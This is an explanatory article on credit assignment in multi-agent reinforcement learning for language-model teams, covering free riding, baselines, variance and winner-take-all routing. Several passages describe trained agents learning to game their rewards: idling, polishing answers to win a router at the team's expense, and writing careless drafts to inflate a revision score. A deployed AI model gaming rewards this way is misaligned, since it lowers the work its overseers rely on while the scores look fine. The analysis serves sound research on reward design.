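# How the choice of credit assignment in multi-agent training rewards or discourages free riding

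## What free riding means when agents are trained together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in an environment that scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts each agent according to the score. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) calls this cooperative only when all agents share a single joint reward. Older work often used video games such as StarCraft, while newer work trains teams of language models that split up a task and message one another. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains swarms of four identical copies with no leader and no roles. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains an organisation in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. Both use parameter sharing, which means that all agents have the same model weights and differ only in their prompts and in what they have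 seen so far.

A team like this produces one result, which is whether the tests pass. But each agent has to learn from a number attached to its own actions, and deciding what that number should be is called the credit assignment problem. If the number is chosen badly, training may reinforce free riding, where an agent contributes little to the joint outcome and the update still makes its behaviour more likely.

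### From a reward to a change in behaviour

Most language-model agents learn by some form of policy gradient, a training method that makes an agent's sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to a number attached to them. In its simplest form the update is

θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here θ stands for the agent's parameters and α for the step size. The agent had the history h in front of it and sampled the action a, to which it gave probability π(a | h). The gradient term is the direction in which to move θ so that a becomes more likely. R is the reward, and b is the baseline, a reference value subtracted from the reward. The difference R − b is the training signal. If it is positive the action becomes more likely next time, if negative less likely, and if zero nothing happens. When b estimates what the agent could normally expect from that position, R − b is the advantage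 of the action, or how much better it did than usual. (A baseline that ignores the action leaves the average update unchanged, as Amato notes, and serves only to reduce noise.)

Suppose a team of four agents solves a certain problem 60% of the time. When it succeeds, R is 1, b is 0.6 and the signal is +0.4. A language model's action is the text it writes, and in s3 every token that every member of the team generated gets the team's signal. If three agents did the work and the fourth wrote "I agree", then "I agree" also gets +0.4. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) starts from the problem that, under a shared final reward, two agents get the same signal even when one of them contributed little or did harm.

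Rewarding an idle agent for its teammates' success on one attempt doesn't mean that training teaches it to idle. On the attempts where the team fails, "I agree" gets −0.6. If the team does equally well whatever the fourth agent writes, the positive and negative updates cancel over many attempts, and training doesn't push the agent in any particular direction. If working would have raised the success rate, working gets the better average.

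### Team reward, own reward, and three behaviours

A team reward is one reward for the joint outcome, given in full to every agent. An own reward belongs to one agent and may conflict with other agents' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the language-model work, describes the general case as a game in which each agent has its own reward, and these rewards may make the agents partners, rivals or something in between.

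Real systems mix shared and local rewards. The outcome-only reward design in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives all agents one point for team success and adds a local reward for any agent whose output has a valid format. *JADE* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions with retrieved documents, combines a shared outcome reward with a format penalty for only the agent that broke the format. These local terms keep outputs well formed but don't discourage idleness, since an agent can produce a valid output with nothing useful in it.

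Three behaviours matter for what follows, and all of them are patterns in what agents do. None requires the agent to intend anything.

An agent free rides when it contributes little to a joint outcome but is still reinforced for that outcome. It exploits a cooperating agent when it raises its own reward by lowering that agent's. It reciprocates when it cooperates with agents that cooperate and stops cooperating with those that do not, which requires repeated encounters and some record of what the others did.

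In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game with 20 tokens per round and counted as free riders those that gave 5 or fewer to the common pool. They prompted the models but did not train them in the game, so the threshold covers only the part of the definition about contributing little. It also works only because tokens are easy to count. Activity is a poor measure in a team that writes proofs, where one agent's single line can be the whole contribution even if another writes ten pages. The literature usually uses the term "lazy agent" for any trained agent whose actions hardly affect the team's result, whatever the cause, so the term doesn't specify whether training reinforced the behavior.

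### A game with four agents

Economists study free riding with the public goods game. Each player has an endowment e and contributes an amount c to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor m and divides it equally among all N players, contributors or not. Player i ends up with

(e − cᵢ) + m · (c₁ + … + c_N) / N

According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, this is a dilemma when m is between 1 and N. The group gains from every contribution because m is above 1, but the contributor gets back less than it put in because m is below N. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a simpler version in which three agents each choose between contributing and keeping.

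In a simple example, four agents each have one unit, which they either keep or contribute. The contributions are doubled and split equally among all four agents.

| Contributors | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each keeper | Team total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

An agent that contributes gives up 1 and gets back a quarter of 2, so it loses 0.5. The other three gain 0.5 each, so the team gains 1. This is true whatever the others do, so an agent that counts only its own payoff always does better by keeping its 1. Free riding and exploitation can also coincide in this game. If all four agents have been contributing and one stops, its payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 and that of each remaining contributor falls from 2 to 1.5.

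Suppose the agents are trained by policy gradient, starting from a point where each contributes half the time. If each agent's reward is its own payoff, it averages 1.25 when it contributes and 1.75 when it keeps. Against a baseline of 1.5, the average signal is −0.25 for contributing and +0.25 for keeping, so training reduces contributions. If each agent's reward is instead the team total, the averages are 6.5 for contributing and 5.5 for keeping. Against a baseline of 6, the signals are +0.5 and −0.5, so training now increases contributions, although only the reward has changed.

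### Why a trained agent ends up idle

When agents receive their own payoffs, a free rider idles because working carries a penalty for it while most of the benefit goes to others. When each agent receives the full team reward, any increase in the team's expected reward from an agent's work raises that agent's own expected reward by the same amount, rather than by a quarter of it. Idling can then benefit the agent only if working carries a penalty larger than the team's entire gain.

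Such costs are common in language-model training because developers pay for tokens and time. In s3, a successful team earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25, which grows with the share of its token allowance the team has used. Failures earn zero however long they took. Jha and colleagues apply the penalty only to successes because applying it to failures would reward a failing team for quitting early.

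Even a charge this mild can reward idleness. Team success in s3 means that at least one agent reaches the right answer. Suppose that each working agent uses its whole token allowance and succeeds independently half the time. Three workers succeed with probability 0.875 and incur a charge of 0.1875, for an expected reward of 0.711. A fourth worker raises the success rate to 0.9375 but also raises the charge to 0.25, and the expected reward falls to 0.703. Training should therefore teach one agent to stay quiet. On a harder problem, where each agent succeeds 30% of the time, the fourth worker raises the expected reward from 0.534 to 0.570. The quiet agent in the easy case is hardly a free rider, because the whole team bears the charge and benefits when that agent stops. If this result is unwanted, the size of the token charge is the thing to reconsider.

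Other systems charge for effort in other ways:

- Zarov and colleagues set a deadline and no length penalty. Planning and messaging use up time that could have gone into the task. They also impose penalties for malformed or failing tool calls, which an agent that calls no tools can't incur.
- The agent-team reward in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes a penalty on latency, computed from token counts and tool time along the longest chain of dependent steps. Work off that chain costs nothing. A separate bonus for delegation and communication pushes against silence.
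- The training reward in *DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, combines partial correctness with the cost of interaction, and JADE puts execution cost into its shared reward.

Some tasks make inaction attractive even when effort isn't penalized. In a trading environment, doing nothing earns zero reward while a bad trade earns a negative one, so early in training a rollout (one complete sampled attempt) in which the agent does nothing may be the best in its batch. Zarov and colleagues exclude zero-reward rollouts from the update in several environments where rewards can be negative, to discourage inaction.

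Noise in the training signal also produces idle agents. Contributing raises an agent's reward on average, but the signal varies so much for other reasons that the agent doesn't learn to contribute. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) describes the team reward as having this problem. The reward is "gradient-correct", the paper's term for a training signal whose average update equals the gradient of the team's expected reward, but each agent's update also includes random variation from every other agent.

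In the four-agent game under a team reward, one agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the random choices of its three teammates change it with a standard deviation of about 0.87. About six samples of each choice are enough to separate the averages by two standard errors. With a hundred agents and the same doubling rule, the teammates' standard deviation is about 5, and the agent needs roughly 200 samples of each choice. Language-model tasks can easily require more. If careful checking by one agent raises the team's success rate from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with checking and 800 without to separate the two rates as clearly. Zhang's survey similarly observes, informally and without giving a rate, that when one final reward covers every decision in a long interaction, the contribution of any single decision gets harder to tell from noise.

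Noise alone leaves an agent roughly where it started or lets it drift, but noise combined with even a small penalty on effort can push the agent towards idling. The agent is penalized for the tokens it uses on every successful attempt, while the benefit of its work shows up only in the average over hundreds of attempts, so it may well learn to save tokens before it learns that they were useful.

Finally, the update formula can itself make training favour short or empty turns, even when effort is not penalised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and monitors while another reasons, in alternating turns. Both agents learn only from the final outcome. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blanks, or copied and summarised what the planner had written.

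Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the training objective, which averages over the turns in a rollout. Each turn therefore has weight 1/2 in a two-turn rollout and 1/6 in a six-turn rollout. If both rollouts reach the right answer and get the same positive advantage, the update reinforces each turn of the short one three times as strongly. Empty replies tend to occur in short rollouts, and Zhang and colleagues found that lazy rollouts had fewer turns early in training. The bias towards short rollouts should come from the successful ones. Failed rollouts should counteract it, because a larger weight on a negative advantage means a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues say that short rollouts are also favoured when advantages are negative, but this doesn't follow from their inequality.

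The evidence that something went wrong is fairly good. The reasoning agent's measured influence on later steps fell well below its level before training. The score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4, a difference of only three problems. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so the division can't be the only cause. Scheduling can introduce a related bias. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reports that when rollouts run asynchronously, the short ones finish first and dominate the early training batches, and its system can discard some of them for that reason.

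A designer who finds an idle agent needs to know which of these is at work, since a better training signal won't fix a token price that is too high or a division by the number of turns. For the signal itself there are six main candidates. Each amounts to a different question about the agent:

- Team reward: how well did the team do?
- Group-relative estimate, as in the widely used training method GRPO: how much better did this rollout do than the average of a group of sampled rollouts?
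- Counterfactual baseline: how much better did the team do than it would on average if this agent redrew its action from its own policy and the others kept theirs?
- Difference reward: how much would the team have lost without this agent, or with a default action in its place?
- Shapley value: how much does this agent add on average, over every order in which the team could assemble?
- Own reward: how much did this agent get for itself?

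## Does the signal change the goal or only the noise?

Some of these six signals train each agent to raise the team's expected reward and differ only in how noisy the updates are. Others train the agent to raise something else. A designer can often tell which kind a signal is before training by checking whether the agent's action can change the number subtracted from the reward. If it can't, the subtraction affects only the noise.

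### Baselines that leave the goal alone

Write g for the gradient term ∇ log π(a | h) in the update. The team reward R is gradient-correct, so the average of g · R is the gradient of the team's expected reward. Now subtract a baseline b. It may be random, and it may depend on the task, on a critic (a learned model that predicts reward) or on what teammates did. Ben-Gal and Tong require only that, for a given history h, the expected value of b be the same for every action a:

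E[b | h, a] = E[b | h]

The baseline then drops out of the average update. The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so g averages to zero in any situation:

Σₐ π(a | h) · ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = ∇ 1 = 0

Since b has the same expected value after every action, it comes out of the average as a constant:

E[g · b | h] = E[b | h] · E[g | h] = 0

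So g · (R − b) has the same average as g · R.

For example, an agent with one parameter, θ, might contribute with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then g is 1 − p when the agent contributes and −p when it keeps. If p is 0.9, subtracting a baseline of 5 changes the update by −0.5 when the agent contributes and by +4.5 when it keeps. The agent contributes nine times as often as it keeps, so the average change is zero.

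A baseline like this can't, on average, change whether a signal reinforces contributing or free riding. In the four-agent game, an agent that learns from its own payoff receives 1 − 0.5c plus 0.5 for each teammate that contributed, where c is 1 if the agent contributes and 0 if it keeps its unit. Subtracting the teammates' part leaves 1 for keeping and 0.5 for contributing. This removes all the noise, so the agent learns more quickly to keep its unit. An agent that learns from the team total receives 4 + c plus 1 for each teammate that contributed. Subtracting everything except c leaves 1 for contributing and 0 for keeping, so the agent learns to contribute.

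The baseline in this example depends on the teammates' actions. This leaves the goal unchanged as long as the teammates didn't react to the agent, because the baseline then cancels out of the agent's average update. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same cancellation for agents that act simultaneously. The cancellation fails when one agent responds to another's work. If one agent writes code and another tests it, a baseline that depends on the tester's report also changes with the coder's action, because good code produces good reports. Better work by the coder then raises the coder's own baseline. Parameter sharing causes no extra difficulty, since the shared weights receive the sum of the agents' updates and each baseline cancels out of its own term.

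Ben-Gal and Tong prove that even an untrained critic, used as the baseline, leaves the average update unchanged, provided it doesn't take the agent's output as input and wasn't fitted on the attempt it is evaluating. A bad critic may add a lot of noise, though.

In practice, the baseline often depends on the agent's own output. GRPO's group mean includes the rollout under evaluation, which breaks the condition. But *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that using the group mean instead of the mean of the other rollouts only scales the update by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With eight rollouts, the updates are 7/8 as large and point in the same direction.

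Other leaks bias the gradient. Ben-Gal and Tong examined a baseline built from how often the sampled answers to a prompt agree. The baseline for each answer left out that answer but used the same agent's answers from other attempts. Their update also subtracts the mean signal of the other attempts from each attempt's signal. Because the other attempts' baselines used the omitted answer, this subtraction brought it back in. In 40 small systems that they could enumerate exactly, the median bias was 17% of the size of the true gradient, and the largest was about twice its size. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports a related failure when the reward is the best result among K samples. Taking the maximum makes the samples' signals depend on one another, so using the mean of the others as a baseline can introduce bias. Such biases can make training settle on a worse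 policy, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns.

### Signals that change the goal

If an agent receives a share w of the team reward R, its average update is the gradient of its own expected reward, E[w · R]. When w is fixed, the goal stays the same, since a quarter of the team reward gives a quarter of the gradient in the same direction. The goal changes when the agent's action can alter w, or when the agent bears the whole cost of contributing but gets only a share of the benefit, as in the public goods game.

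Shares that respond to the agent's action are common in routed systems, where several agents each propose an answer and a router deploys one. Under winner-take-all, the agent whose answer the router deploys gets the whole reward. In a two-agent example from Ben-Gal and Tong, the router deploys agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is what the team would lose on average if the designer removed agent 1 and the router always deployed agent 2's answer. The displaced return is what agent 2 would have earned in the 80% of cases that go to agent 1.

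| Which answers are correct | Average team reward | Agent 1 receives under winner-take-all | Agent 1's contribution | Return displaced from agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1's | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2's | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

In every row, agent 1 receives its contribution plus the return the team would have earned without it. When both answers are correct, agent 1 receives 0.8 even though the team would have earned the same return without it. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 lowers the team's return by 0.8 but receives no penalty.

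Overpayment doesn't by itself distort learning. If the router chose agent 1 80% of the time whatever it wrote, agent 1 couldn't influence the displaced return, which would therefore be a valid baseline. The trouble starts when what agent 1 writes changes the router's choice. Ben-Gal and Tong's theorem makes this precise. Let Uᵢ be agent i's expected income under winner-take-all. Some agent always collects the reward, so the team's expected reward J is the sum of all the Uᵢ. Agent i's average update is the gradient of Uᵢ with respect to its own parameters, and its error is

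∇ᵢUᵢ − ∇ᵢJ = −∇ᵢ Σ_{j≠i} Uⱼ

The error is therefore a push to reduce what the competitors earn, which is exploitation in the sense defined earlier.

For example, let agent 2 be right 70% of the time. Agent 1 can write a plain answer, which is right 60% of the time and which the router picks half the time. Or it can write a polished answer, which is right only 50% of the time but which the router picks 80% of the time. (Assume that the router can't tell right from wrong.)

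| Agent 1's style | Agent 1's income | Agent 2's income | Team reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Polished | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

Winner-take-all credit trains agent 1 to polish its writing, because polishing raises its reward by 0.10. Polishing also lowers agent 2's reward by 0.21, which leaves the team worse off by 0.11, so a team reward would train agent 1 to write plainly instead.

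It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In eight toy routed systems, Ben-Gal and Tong found that winner-take-all always did worse than the team reward, reaching 85% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 99% for the team reward. When they measured the updates of language-model agents, they couldn't statistically distinguish the bias from zero. The mean squared size of the winner-take-all updates was 0.60 times that of the team-reward updates, so a signal can be less noisy than the team reward and still train agents toward the wrong goal.

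They also warn that winner-take-all can favour risky outputs over good safe ones. Their proof compares an answer that always earns 0.5 with one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, under a router that is more likely to choose the better answer. Against a rival answer that earns 0.5, the gamble raises the agent's income from 0.25 to 0.31. It also raises the team reward from 0.50 to 0.56, because the router rejects many of the answers that would earn 0. The example therefore shows that the agent's income depends on risk, but it does not show that taking risks is a fault.

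Subtracting a reference score also changes the goal if the agent can influence that score. Suppose a designer wants to reward revision and gives an agent the score of its final text minus the score of its first draft. A careful draft scores 0.6 and leads to a final text that scores 0.8, so the signal is 0.2. A careless draft scores 0.2 and leads to a final text that scores 0.7, so the signal is 0.5. The agent learns to write careless drafts, even though the final text is worse, because it controls the draft score that the designer subtracts as if it were a baseline.

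Sometimes designers change the goal on purpose. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) train agents that have their own rewards, and add a term for how well the other agents are doing. In the four-agent game, one such term would be the average payoff of the other three, multiplied by a weight. Contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises each of the others' by 0.5, so the agent learns to contribute once the weight exceeds 1. The term can be added to the reward or directly to the number that multiplies g. As Mohamed and colleagues note, a term added to that number changes the average update only if it depends on the agent's action; otherwise it is another baseline.

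### What the noise costs

An agent can learn much faster from one signal than from another with the same average. To gauge the noise that teammates add under a team reward, Kuba and colleagues compare updates that use the joint outcome with updates that average over what teammates might do. Their bound on the extra variance grows in proportion to the number of teammates. With a counterfactual baseline, the bound no longer depends on team size, but it still depends on how much the agent's own choice can change the result.

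Ben-Gal and Tong split the variance of an agent's update into a floor that no baseline removes, a penalty for using a baseline other than the best one, and noise from everything else. Write the signal as X = R̄ − b + ζ. Here R̄ is the expected reward once all the agents have acted. The baseline b doesn't depend on the agent's action, and ζ is leftover noise that averages to zero, such as the router's random draw. Then

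Var(g · X) = Var(g · (R̄ − b\*)) + E[|g|² · (b − b\*)²] + E[|g|² · ζ²]

where Var adds up the variances over all the agent's parameters. The best baseline b\* is the reward to expect given what the teammates did, with each possible action of the agent weighted by |g|². The weighting matters because rare actions move the parameters furthest.

Kuba and colleagues give an example in which an agent takes one of three actions, worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average value is 11.7, but the best baseline is 43.7. Using the best baseline instead of the average cuts the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673.

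A noisier update calls for a smaller learning rate. Let L be a bound on how quickly the gradient of J changes as the parameters move. A step of size α along an update u then raises J by at least α ∇J · u − (L/2) α² |u|². If u is right on average, this is positive on average whenever

α < 2 |∇J|² / (L · E|u|²)

E|u|² is the squared gradient plus the variance, so more variance leaves less room for α.

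Suppose each agent in the four-agent game contributes half the time, so that g is +0.5 or −0.5, and trains on the team total. The average update is then 0.25 whichever baseline the designer picks.

| Baseline | Variance of the update | Largest learning rate the formula allows, relative to no baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.19 | 1 |
| 6, the average team total | 0.19 | 37 |
| 4.5 plus 1 for each contributing teammate | 0 | 148 |

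The variance floor is zero in this game, with no leftover noise, but it is usually above zero. If the designer measured the team total with a random error of standard deviation 1, the variance in every row would rise by 0.25, and no choice of baseline would remove the increase.

Ben-Gal and Tong's results in eight toy systems support this. They compared the team reward with five other gradient-correct signals in each system. In 36 of the 40 comparisons, the signal with the smaller mean squared update at the start gave the higher average return over training. In a test with nine language-model agents, a less noisy signal allowed twice the learning rate.

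### When two correct baselines lead to different behaviour

The invariance proof covers the average update at a fixed policy. In a real training run, each sample moves the policy by a finite step, and the next sample comes from the changed policy. Chance results early in training can therefore reinforce themselves, and the baseline affects how strongly they do.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrate this with bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. Suppose that an agent can work, which earns 1, or idle, which earns 0, and that it works with probability p. They use natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the sampled action was unlikely. The parameter θ that controls p then moves as follows:

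| Baseline | Change in θ after working | Change in θ after idling | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | +2α/p | −α/(1 − p) | α |
| 0.5 | +0.5α/p | +0.5α/(1 − p) | α |

Both baselines are constants, so both satisfy the invariance condition and give the same average change. With a baseline of 0.5, every sample makes working more likely. With a baseline of −1, idling earns a signal of 0 − (−1) = +1, so an agent that idles becomes more likely to idle again. Starting from p = 0.5 with α = 0.5, three idle draws bring p down to 0.27, then 0.16, then 0.09. The chance of those three draws is about 31%. A single draw of working would still cause a step large enough to reverse the fall, but such a draw is now unlikely. Chung and colleagues ran this bandit with a baseline of −1 for 200 steps, 100 times at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that got stuck on the worse option rose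 with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

Lower variance doesn't always help. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline with the smallest variance can fall below 0.7. When it does, picking the second-best option makes that option more likely, and some runs settle on it permanently. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the best option more likely after every draw. Chung and colleagues prove that training with such a baseline always reaches the best option, even though its variance is larger. They saw the same pattern in a small maze with several goals. The lowest baseline left the agent with a policy that reached no goal, while higher baselines kept it exploring.

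In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, Mei and colleagues (2023) explain why the usual baseline, the policy's expected reward, works for natural policy gradient. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline, so lower variance can't be the reason. Without the baseline, if the agent samples one action t times in a row, the probability of choosing any other can shrink exponentially in t, and the agent may never try the better action. The baseline keeps that probability from shrinking faster than about 1/t, so every action eventually comes up again. It does this because the agent's expected reward approaches what an action earns as the agent settles on it, which weakens the signal for repeating that action.

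An agent that eventually learns the best action can take a long time to do so. In one simulation, Mei and colleagues started an agent with an 88% probability of choosing an action worth 0.95, when the best action was worth 0.97 and the rewards were very noisy. The agent took about eight million updates to move away from the worse action.

Idle agents can also arise under a perfectly correct team reward. If the team already succeeds on most tasks and the critic underestimates the reward, nearly every message gets a positive signal, including "I agree". An agent that sends many such messages early may learn to keep sending them before it has tried enough useful work. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that graded rewards can have a similar effect in GRPO, because a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it beats the group's mean. If four wrong answers score 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, training reinforces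 the last two.

This effect may be limited. The strongest results concern natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the agent in the two-option bandit does reach the better option, although in their simulations it could stay near the worse one for a long time. Language models may also be fairly robust to the choice of baseline. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant of 0, which reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones, or of 1, which penalizes wrong answers and ignores correct ones. On science questions, both did about as well as the group mean when scored on a single answer per question. That experiment trained one model on right-or-wrong rewards, so there was no idle teammate to collect credit for someone else's answer. For a team, it seems sensible to keep the baseline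 close to the current success rate and to watch for agents that settle into a habit early.

### Sorting the signals

The table classifies each signal by its average update, taking the team's expected reward as the goal. A "conditional" signal is gradient-correct only if the condition in the last column holds.

| Signal | Class | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | Gradient-correct | Its average update is the team gradient by definition |
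| Team reward minus a critic's prediction | Conditional | The critic must not read the agent's output or any reply to it |
| Group-relative estimate | Conditional | The group must consist of independent rollouts from the same starting point; means taken across agents need separate care |
| Counterfactual baseline | Conditional | The teammates' actions it keeps must not be replies to this agent's action |
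| Difference reward | Conditional | The result without the agent must not depend on what the agent did |
| Difference between two critic predictions, one with the agent's output and one without | Conditional | The critic must be accurate, because one prediction reads the agent's output |
| Shapley value | Conditional | Every marginal contribution in the average must itself be a valid signal |
| Fixed share of the team reward | Gradient-correct up to scale | The agent must not bear private costs in full |
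| Share that the agent's action can change | Goal-changing | The agent learns to raise its own income |
| Winner-take-all | Goal-changing | Harmless only if the agent's output can't affect what its competitors earn |
| Reward minus a reference that the agent can move | Goal-changing | The agent can gain by lowering the reference |
| Charge for the agent's tokens or time | Goal-changing | The agent learns to raise reward minus cost |
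| Own reward, with or without a social preference | Goal-changing | The agent follows the team's goal only where the two rewards agree |

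## Giving every agent the same team reward

Giving every agent the team reward produces, by definition, the correct gradient for the team's objective, and the designer doesn't have to estimate what each agent contributed. That makes it the natural default, but researchers disagree about how well agents can learn from it. The main argument against it dates back to 2017 experiments in which one agent did the work and the other did almost nothing. The evidence for it comes from StarCraft and, since November 2026, from a large training run with language models.

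### Where the lazy agent comes from

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent saw only a few squares around itself and both received the same reward. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and they usually took the action with the highest estimate but sometimes took a random one to explore. When one central learner chose the actions of both agents, it learned inefficient policies in which only one agent was active.

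When one agent learns something useful first, the other agent's exploration gets in its way and lowers the team reward, so training discourages that exploration. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average, so that player learns to stop shooting.

In the game Fetch, the team earns 3 points for picking up an item and 5 for delivering it. Suppose agent 1 alone delivers ten items, for 80 points. Agent 2 is still unskilled and blocks the corridor when it joins in, so the pair delivers only seven items, for 56 points. If both were skilled, they could take turns and deliver sixteen, for 128 points. If agent 2 joins in half the time, the average team reward is 68. Policy gradient with this average as the baseline gives agent 2 a signal of −12 for joining in and +12 for standing aside.

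This signal is correct, because at agent 2's current skill level, joining in does hurt the team. The policy gradient measures the effect of small changes to the current policies, so it doesn't reflect that agent 2 would eventually help the team if it practiced. A better baseline would only make agent 2 learn more quickly to stand aside.

Sunehag and colleagues described a different problem for agents that learn independently from the team reward. Such an agent receives "spurious" rewards for things its teammates did out of its sight, which is the noise problem from the previous section. Later papers confused the two problems. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) attributes lazy agents to independent learning, although the 2017 explanation concerned the central learner. The 2017 abstract may have contributed to the confusion, because it mentions both problems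 and both kinds of learner in one sentence. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of lazy agents whether noise, obstruction or something else caused them.

The remedy in 2017 was value decomposition. The learner approximates the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one term per agent:

Q(h¹, …, hᵈ, a¹, …, aᵈ) ≈ Q̃₁(h¹, a¹) + … + Q̃_d(hᵈ, aᵈ)

Each agent's term takes only that agent's history and action as input, and training adjusts all the terms together so that their sum predicts the team reward. The training data doesn't label which agent earned which part of the reward. But agent 1's observations are usually the best predictor of agent 1's deliveries, so agent 1's term tends to account for the reward from those deliveries. In Fetch, each agent's learned term rose shortly before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries.

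In the paper that named the problem, agents with value decomposition did much better than independent or centralized learners across seven tasks, with ten runs of each. But value decomposition wasn't always enough to prevent laziness, which came back in the single-corridor version of Fetch when the agents had separate weights. Agents that shared weights and received a label for their role learned that task perfectly.

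### Team rewards in StarCraft

A few years later, researchers found that a plain team reward could work well with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. PPO computes the ratio of a sampled action's probability after the update to its probability before. Once that ratio has moved in the reinforced direction by more than a set fraction, often 20%, the sample stops contributing to the gradient.

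Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, trained teams of StarCraft units by giving every unit the full team reward. The critic predicted reward from each unit's own observations. On three hard maps, this "independent PPO" clearly beat QMIX, a successor to value decomposition that combines the agents' terms more flexibly than a sum. Without PPO's limit on policy changes, the method did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't have the same effect as the limit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the limit protects agents from sudden changes in their teammates' behaviour.

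Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested 23 StarCraft maps and three other environments. They also tried "multi-agent PPO", in which the critic receives information about the whole battlefield during training. On easy maps every method won nearly all its games. These are some of the harder ones:

| Map | Multi-agent PPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
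| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 95.3% |
| MMM2 (mixed units) | 90.6% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |

Neither multi-agent PPO nor independent PPO estimates what an individual agent contributed. Multi-agent PPO's broader critic affects only the noise, and it seems to matter more in larger teams. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, both methods averaged about 24 points with two players. With five players, multi-agent PPO averaged 23.0, independent PPO 20.8 and value decomposition 21.3.

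These results show that a team reward can produce strong teams, but they don't isolate the effect of individual credit, because PPO and QMIX differ in many ways besides how they assign credit. Win rates also don't show whether every unit helped, since a team of 27 marines might win most of its battles with one marine idle.

PPO also needed careful settings. Yu and colleagues found that it performed poorly below a certain batch size, and that splitting each batch into four parts made training fail on every map where they tried it. On the "corridor" map, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared independent PPO's 80% win rate with 0% for an early implementation of multi-agent PPO. Yu and colleagues later got 100% with multi-agent PPO on the same map. Both implementations used the team reward, so the difference came from implementation details. The amount of training data also mattered. On the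 MMM2 map, multi-agent PPO won only 52% of games, while RODE, a method that learns roles for the agents, won 90% with the same number of training steps.

StarCraft may also lack a difficulty that other tasks have, called relative overgeneralisation. Suppose two units gain 10 if they attack together, lose 10 if only one attacks, and get 0 if both hold back. If each attacks a quarter of the time, attacking earns −5 on average and holding back earns −2.5, so both learn to hold back. Attacking is better only if the teammate attacks more than a third of the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO is prone to this problem in principle, but they saw no sign of it on these maps. They suggest this is because a battle unfolds over many steps, which lets agents coordinate through a series of easier decisions.

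### Avalon-M1

Avalon-M1 applies a similarly simple design to language models. Its CEO agent and up to eight specialist agents share one model with 120 billion parameters and work together through a message board and shared files. For each task, Zarov and colleagues sample 16 rollouts, add up all the agents' rewards in each one, and compare each total with the average total. Every token that any agent wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's resulting advantage.

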